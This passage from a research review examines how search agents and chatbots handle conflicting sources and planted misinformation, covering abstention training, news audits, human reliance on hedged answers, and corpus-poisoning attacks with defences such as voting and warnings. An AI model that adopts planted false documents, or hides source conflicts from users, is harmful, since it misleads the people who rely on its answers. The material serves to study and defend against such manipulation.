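The agent also earns up to 0.45 points for retrieving the primary passage and the articles leading to it, whatever it answers. Training subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts from each attempt's reward but doesn't divide the result by the standard deviation. Dividing would have cancelled the size of the penalty, as Che and colleagues also found.

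If the agent has found the primary passage, a penalty of 0.1 makes answering worthwhile above 9% confidence, so the rule looks very permissive. The rule is stricter when the agent hasn't found the passage. If the agent then estimates a 25% chance that the evidence is missing, it earns 0.25 points on average by abstaining, as much as it would get for an answer that was certain to be correct.

The table below shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The second column covers questions that the model answered correctly without false pages, and selective accuracy is an average over seven ordinary question sets.

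| Training | Adopts the false answer, 8 false pages | Finds the primary passage, 8 false pages | Abstains when evidence is missing | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 7.1% | 49.2% | 41.1% |
| Reward for right answers only | 67.7% | 15.9% | 1.4% | 37.2% |
| EchoSpec, examples only | 47.2% | 21.0% | 33.1% | 47.0% |
| EchoSpec, both stages | 28.9% | 25.8% | 37.6% | 47.1% |

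Both stages helped lower the rate of false answers. The rate was also lower with two other search methods, without retraining (29.4% and 25.1%), and for Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 70.0% to 30.6%. Even so, the trained Qwen model answered only 16.7% of all questions correctly when there were eight false pages.

The training must have changed more than how the agent searches. When Yang and colleagues forced Search-R1 to make at least three searches, it found the primary passage in 29.5% of runs, slightly more often than the EchoSpec agent, yet it still adopted the false answer 55.5% of the time. It often searched for the false answer, which returned more passages repeating it, and it went with the answer most passages gave even after finding the primary passage. Agents therefore have to learn how to use the evidence as well as find it.

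Some of the agent's resistance to false pages depends on familiar wording. Qwen3-32B wrote the false pages used in training. The EchoSpec agent adopted the false answer 19.0% of the time on test pages written by the same model, and 38.8% of the time on pages written by another model, Phi-4. The difference arose almost entirely in runs that missed the primary passage. In those runs, the agent followed 57.0% of Phi-4's false claims and abstained only 15.2% of the time.

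The abstention results are less convincing. The trained Qwen model abstained on 37.6% of questions with missing evidence and 27.8% of those with the evidence intact. That gap of about 10 points is no clear improvement on the models before training. Llama-3.1-8B did much better, abstaining on 52.5% and 25.0% respectively, but in a single training run. A model trained to abstain can also stop doing so in a new setting. The search agent from *To Answer or to Abstain* was rewarded in training for giving up on hard questions, yet it almost never abstained in these tests. When it was limited to four searches, about 60% of its runs on questions with missing evidence ended with the agent requesting a fifth.

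EchoSpec also leaves the user unaware of conflicts that the agent does resolve. In the Hearst example, the trained agent read pages that gave 1890, kept searching until it reached the article that gave 1887, and answered "1887". The answer is right, but a user who has seen 1890 elsewhere gets no explanation. The agent can only answer or abstain, and none of its rewards depends on whether it mentions the conflicting pages.

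## What is stated uncertainty worth where misinformation is common?

A model that never mentions conflicts does little harm if its sources rarely disagree. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) measured how often sources disagree by running 1,510 questions through Google and keeping up to ten results for each. Earlier researchers had labelled all of these questions unambiguous, yet about 25% returned conflicting answers. For example, results for the release date of the rapper Kendrick Lamar's first album suggested July 2011, June 2003 and the end of the 2010s.

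The 25% figure is approximate. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read the short extract that Google shows for each result and noted which answer it gave. A question counted as having a conflict if its extracts gave more than one answer. Only one worker labelled each question. When one of the researchers relabelled 50 of them, the two sets of labels agreed only moderately on which had a conflict (Cohen's kappa was 0.615, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The rate also varied from 19% to 29% between the three parts of the dataset.

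The 25% rate doesn't measure misinformation either, because an outdated page or an extract that only seems to answer the question can also create a conflict under this definition. The rate varies with the kind of question, from about 20% for questions beginning with "who" to almost 40% for "how" questions. The share was 65% in the set by Cattan and colleagues, but that includes complementary answers, which don't contradict each other.

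Counting votes often doesn't settle these conflicts, because at least half of the results supported the same answer in only 29% of them. GPT-4o mini gave exactly the expected answer to 42.5% of the questions with a conflict and 54.1% of those without. The gap was 17 percentage points for Claude 3 Sonnet and 9 for Phi-3 Medium, an open model from Microsoft. Exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently, so the true accuracies are higher. The questions with conflicts may also be harder for other reasons, so the conflicts may not account for the whole gap.

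### What chatbots do with false news claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has audited chatbots since 2024. Each audit tests them on ten false claims that are spreading online. According to Euronews (2025), NewsGuard puts each claim to the chatbots as a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt meant to get around their safeguards. The table separates repeated falsehoods from non-answers. It draws on NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), its June 2025 report and the July edition of its *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

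| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard's (2025) headline finding was that the chatbots' rate of false claims had nearly doubled in a year, but their combined failure rate, which also counts non-answers as failures, fell from 49% to 35%. Whether the chatbots got better or worse therefore depends on the penalty for an error. Under the earlier scoring rule, with a penalty of $L$ for each repeated falsehood, the chatbots scored $51-18L$ points per 100 prompts in August 2024 and $65-35L$ a year later. The later chatbots score higher only when $L$ is below 0.82. At $L=3$, the score drops from −3 to −40.

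The fall in non-answers is better established than the rise in falsehoods. Non-answers declined in every audit in the table, and Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) gives a plausible reason: the makers had updated their chatbots to answer more prompts and given them access to the web. The rate of falsehoods jumped by 15 points between July and August 2025, almost as much as over the whole year. With only ten claims per audit, a few unusually hard-to-check claims can change the average a lot.

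Differences between chatbots are based on even less data. According to The Decoder, Claude repeated 10% of the false claims in August 2025 and Gemini 16.67%, which would be three and five replies out of 30. Perplexity repeated almost half, after debunking every claim a year earlier. In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

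These rates don't describe what an ordinary user sees, because a third of the prompts are designed to elicit a falsehood. NewsGuard also sells its data for training and safeguarding AI models, so it benefits when chatbots appear to need better information about sources. This commercial interest makes audits by others more valuable, but it isn't a reason to dismiss the results.

### Caveats in the sixth paragraph

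A July 2026 test without the malicious prompts had more favourable results. NPR, the American public broadcaster, worked with NewsGuard to test six chatbots on 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies, and reported the results in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NewsGuard's staff asked each chatbot one neutral and one leading question about each narrative, and NPR graded the replies. On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise of "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", a question about a historic site that Russia had shelled.

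NPR isn't fully independent of NewsGuard, which supplied the claims and the fact-checks, and news organisations compete with chatbots for an audience. But the grading rules are unusually clear. A reply counted as a debunking only if it corrected the claim at the start, accurately analysed the premise or the sources at some point, and reached the right conclusion. A reply that did only some of this was "muddled", and NPR counted it as a failure.

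This middle category matters because a reply can contain a correct warning and still mislead. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine, which had never published such a story. Meta AI added in the sixth paragraph of its reply that it had found no official confirmation. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing but doubted that they excuse a reply that repeats disinformation first. Google objected that many "failed" replies gave useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unrepresentative.

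NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search. It counted a search as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the false claim without challenge. By a similar standard, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped generating summaries for them. This is a form of abstention, though the search results can still repeat the false claim.

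Another test shows that a tool's willingness to answer is a poor indicator of its reliability. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared how well eight AI search tools cite news. ChatGPT Search was the only one to answer all 200 queries, and it was completely right on 28% and completely wrong on 57%, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). Columbia Journalism Review may have a stake in the result, since it belongs to the profession whose work these tools should credit. The test also concerned citations rather than false claims.

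### One hundred questions

An invented example with 100 questions shows when caution is useful. A system would correctly answer 92% of the 60 questions with clean evidence and 43% of the 40 with conflicting evidence. It could answer every question, abstain on all 40 conflicting cases, or abstain whenever a detector flags a conflict. The detector flags 75% of the conflicting cases but also 10% of the clean ones, so the system would withhold 36 answers.

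| Policy | Right | Wrong | Points, $L=1$ | Points, $L=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 72.4 | 27.6 | 44.8 | −10.4 |
| Abstain on all 40 conflicts | 55.2 | 4.8 | 50.4 | 40.8 |
| Abstain when the detector flags a conflict | 54.0 | 10.0 | 44.0 | 23.9 |

With the detector, the system is slightly worse off than with no caution at all when an error costs 1 point, and much better off when it costs 3. The reason is in the 36 withheld answers, of which 18.4 would have been right and 17.6 wrong. Withholding them pays only if

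$$L>\frac{\text{right answers withheld}}{\text{wrong answers withheld}}=\frac{18.4}{17.6}\approx1.05$$

The same detector is less useful where conflicts are rarer, because a larger share of its flags are false alarms. The next table changes only the share of questions with a conflict.

| Questions with a conflict | The detector pays if $L$ is above |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 |
| 10% | 2.3 |
| 25% | 1.3 |
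| 40% | 1.05 |
| 80% | 0.8 |

A detector that helps on a subject full of planted falsehoods can do harm on everyday questions, even with the same error rates. An operator who tests it mostly on conflicts will overestimate how much it helps ordinary users.

The result is even more sensitive to how accurately the model answers when sources conflict. The accuracies in the example are close to those in the health experiment when the context contained only the correct page or only the false one. With both pages, the six models averaged about 77% accuracy. If the 40 conflicts in the example were like that, the detector would withhold far more right answers than wrong ones, and $L$ would have to be above 3.9. Abstaining is most valuable where the false claim has displaced the true one, but a detector that compares sources finds no conflict if they all repeat the same falsehood.

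### Defences against planted documents

*On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, by Pan and colleagues (2023), is an early test of defences against deliberate falsehoods. They had GPT-3.5 write false documents and added them to two collections, one of 21 million passages from Wikipedia and one of 3.3 million passages from news articles. The questions used with the news collection were mostly about COVID-19. One question was what minimum vaccine effectiveness would satisfy Anthony Fauci, then a leading US health official. The right answer was 70%, but the false documents gave 50%.

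The false passages made up at most about 0.1% of either collection, but deliberate falsehoods cut the share of correct answers by 14% to 87%, depending on the system and the type of document. The simplest attack, which restated the false answer in ten different ways, usually did the most damage. The losses were generally larger on the news questions, and Pan and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of good evidence on recent events. According to NPR, Wack similarly found in later work on chatbots that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce.

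Pan and colleagues tried three defences. The first was a classifier that detects machine-written text. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00 when they trained it on documents like those in the test, but only 0.51 to 0.65 when they trained it on other machine-written text, so it would help little against an attacker who uses an unknown model.

The second was a warning in the prompt that some passages might be misleading. The third was voting, in which the system divides the passages into groups, answers the question from each group separately and returns the most frequent answer. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on the Wikipedia questions when GPT-3.5 reads the passages. GPT-3.5 scored 37.1% before the false documents were added.

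| False documents | No defence | Warning | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles written to support a false answer | 30.1 | 32.5 | 33.3 |
| Real passages with the answer changed | 27.3 | 25.5 | 30.7 |
| False answer restated ten times | 23.7 | 23.7 | 29.0 |

The warning helped in one case, did harm in another and made no difference in the third. Voting recovered between a third and a half of the lost accuracy, but it requires several answers to every question. Pan and colleagues don't report how voting performs on the clean collection, so some of the gain may be unrelated to misinformation. Giving the model more passages to dilute the false ones hardly helped and sometimes made the loss worse.

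Voting hides disagreement between groups of passages. If three groups give 70% and two give 50%, the user sees only "70%". The system could report the split without extra computation, although copies of a false document in several groups would distort it.

Later tests suggest that the effect of warnings depends on the model. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, gave six models false passages about questions that the models could answer without help. A simple warning made GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini less likely to switch to the false answer, but it made no significant difference to four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. All six models also accepted more falsehoods when the passage came in its own user message than when it shared a message with the question. The difference was mostly 5 to 8 points, but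 it averaged 22 in Mistral-7B.

Other small models have responded to warnings, including some in the MemToC test and those that discussed a question in groups in Becker and colleagues' experiment. An operator therefore can't assume that a warning will work on one model because it worked on another. None of these experiments measured whether a warning made the models tell the user about the conflict.

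### Silencing a cautious model

If a system abstains whenever its sources conflict, an attacker can suppress a true answer by introducing a source that visibly contradicts it, even if the false answer is unconvincing.

In the example, the system with the detector answers 54 of the 60 clean questions and gets about 50 right. If someone plants a contradiction for every one of these questions, and each behaves like the existing conflicts, the system answers only 15 and gets about 6 right. A system that always answers would get about 26 right but would also make 34 false statements, compared with about 9 from the cautious system. Caution still protects users from most of these false statements, but the attacker has removed almost nine in ten of the correct answers users used to get.

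No experiment here measured such an attack on a deployed chatbot, but Pan and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a 200-word false document would cost only 1 to 4 US cents. A propagandist may also be satisfied if the chatbot doesn't give an answer. After the shelling of the Ukrainian monastery, a reply of "I can't tell who was responsible" would have served Russia almost as well as a reply blaming Ukraine.

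A model that reports a conflict between sources avoids staying silent, but it can create false balance, and an attacker can aim for that instead. "Sources disagree about who shelled the monastery" is literally true once a single outlet has published the false version. An even-handed report therefore lets anyone with a website make a settled fact look disputed.

Hedged wording can also keep language models from labelling a false claim as false. In *On Fact and Frequency*, van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025) took false climate statements that GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-V2 16B had correctly labelled as false, then reworded them to express uncertainty. The models stopped calling about a quarter of the reworded statements false, and nearly half when the rewording used phrases such as "it is believed that".

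That change isn't always a mistake. "Some people believe the earth is flat" is true, even though the belief is false. Van de Sande and colleagues deliberately take no position on what the models should have replied. But a reader may remember the claim and forget the qualification. If a chatbot softens a falsehood to "some sources say" instead of correcting it, automated checks may also fail to flag it. The study covers only false claims about one subject, so it doesn't show how often hedging would make models express doubt about true ones.

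### Naming the stronger side

One way to reduce these drawbacks is to weigh the sources instead of treating every contradiction as equal. A crude version of this failed on ordinary search results. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini only the results from sites that a fixed rule classed as trusted, its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the expected answer, fell from 59.3 to 57.5 on questions with a conflict and from 70.1 to 63.6 on the others. The filter probably removed useful pages along with unreliable ones. A better way of judging sources might still work, but this result shows that a fixed filter can do more harm than good when most conflicts don't come from misinformation.

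A reply can also describe where a claim comes from. When asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. NPR quotes this as an example of what chatbots do well. Identifying the source of the contested numbers gives readers a reason to doubt them, and the reply doesn't suggest that both sides are equally credible.

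OpenAI and Anthropic both say they aim for something like this. OpenAI pointed NPR to a rule that its assistant should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support, and Anthropic said Claude is meant to note when claims are disputed or sources conflict. NPR found that practice is less consistent. Claude's unsuccessful replies cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones, so poor sources may have contributed to its errors. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again and summarise it, which he finds usually improves the answer.

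The value of a report with a verdict depends on how accurately it attributes positions to its sources. NPR cites a Washington University in St. Louis study that found about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries lacked support in the cited pages. If a model attributes the wrong position to a source, a reader who trusts the attribution is worse informed than one who got a plain answer.

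Suppose the system replaces its 36 abstentions on the 100 questions with conflict reports, of which 30 identify real conflicts and 6 are false alarms. If each correct report adds 0.3 points for the reader and each false alarm subtracts 0.3, the reports add 7.2 points in total. At $L=1$ the system then scores 51.2, compared with 44.8 for always answering and slightly less than that for abstaining. The values are invented, but the example shows that an imperfect detector is much easier to justify if it triggers a useful report instead of an abstention.

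### What readers do with a hedge

Stated uncertainty helps only if readers act on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* found large differences between phrases such as "I'm pretty sure" and "I believe", and also tested how people learn from a model's mistakes. Participants played a game in which an AI agent called Marvin named the capitals of little-known countries. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one and scored 0 for choosing to look it up. The scoring rule is the same as for the 100 questions with $L=1$, except that here the reader decides whether to use the answer.

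In the first part, participants saw only how each reply began. They relied on Marvin about 90% of the time both when it sounded certain and when it made a plain statement. When it sounded unsure, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. People therefore treat a plain answer as a confident one, so leaving out a conflict has the same effect as telling readers there isn't one.

Other participants played 50 rounds in which they saw Marvin's full answers and learned whether their decisions were correct. When confident phrases came only with right answers and hedges only with wrong ones, 97% of decisions were correct. For two other groups, five of the first 20 answers were misleading, and the rest followed the reliable pattern.

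| Marvin's behaviour in the first 20 rounds | Correct decisions, first 20 rounds | Correct decisions, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Confident in five wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Hedged five right answers | 66% | 98% |

Too much hedging did more damage at first, but people recovered from it completely. People who started with an overconfident Marvin did not fully recover, even though it was reliable for the next 30 rounds. They also relied on hedged answers more often than participants in the first part of the study (9% against 3%), so false confidence had made the hedges less informative too. For a chatbot that people use every day, this is an argument for hedging when it is unsure.

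The evidence is limited because each group had only 25 people, all from the United States, and *Relying on the Unreliable* excluded the worst-performing 20% to remove careless participants. Half of Marvin's answers were also wrong, which makes caution unusually valuable. If a system were right 95% of the time, the same hedges would lead people to look up many correct answers.

People also seem to dislike the hedges that help them. *Relying on the Unreliable* examined a reward model trained on human ratings of replies. Its average score was 4.03 for plain statements about capitals, 0.82 for confident ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. In the underlying ratings, people chose hedged texts slightly less often than plain ones. Training a chatbot on such ratings will therefore teach it to hedge less, even if its users would make better decisions with the hedges.

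Larger experiments support the view that hedges can improve decisions. In 2024, Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions with answers from a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." made participants agree with the system less and answer more accurately, mainly because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Conflict reports are usually worded impersonally ("sources disagree"), so they may need to be more specific to have the same effect.

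Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own token-probability confidence. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's standard explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Wording the explanations to match the model's confidence brought people's confidence closer to the model's. But like Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, this method would pass on any false confidence that a misleading document had caused in the model.

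These experiments tested hedges, not reports of which sources disagree. The closest evidence on how people handle conflicting sources comes from the workers who labelled search results for Liu and colleagues. When the results conflicted, the workers had to choose the correct answer and give their reasons. They most often chose the answer that most results supported. They also cited trustworthy sources and their own common sense, but few relied on publication dates.

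Only 12 people passed the test for this work, and they may have been more careful than ordinary readers. But if readers in general count pages in the same way, a report that "five pages give A and one gives B" could mislead them as easily as copies mislead a model. To avoid this, the report would also have to include the fact that the five pages repeat a single source.
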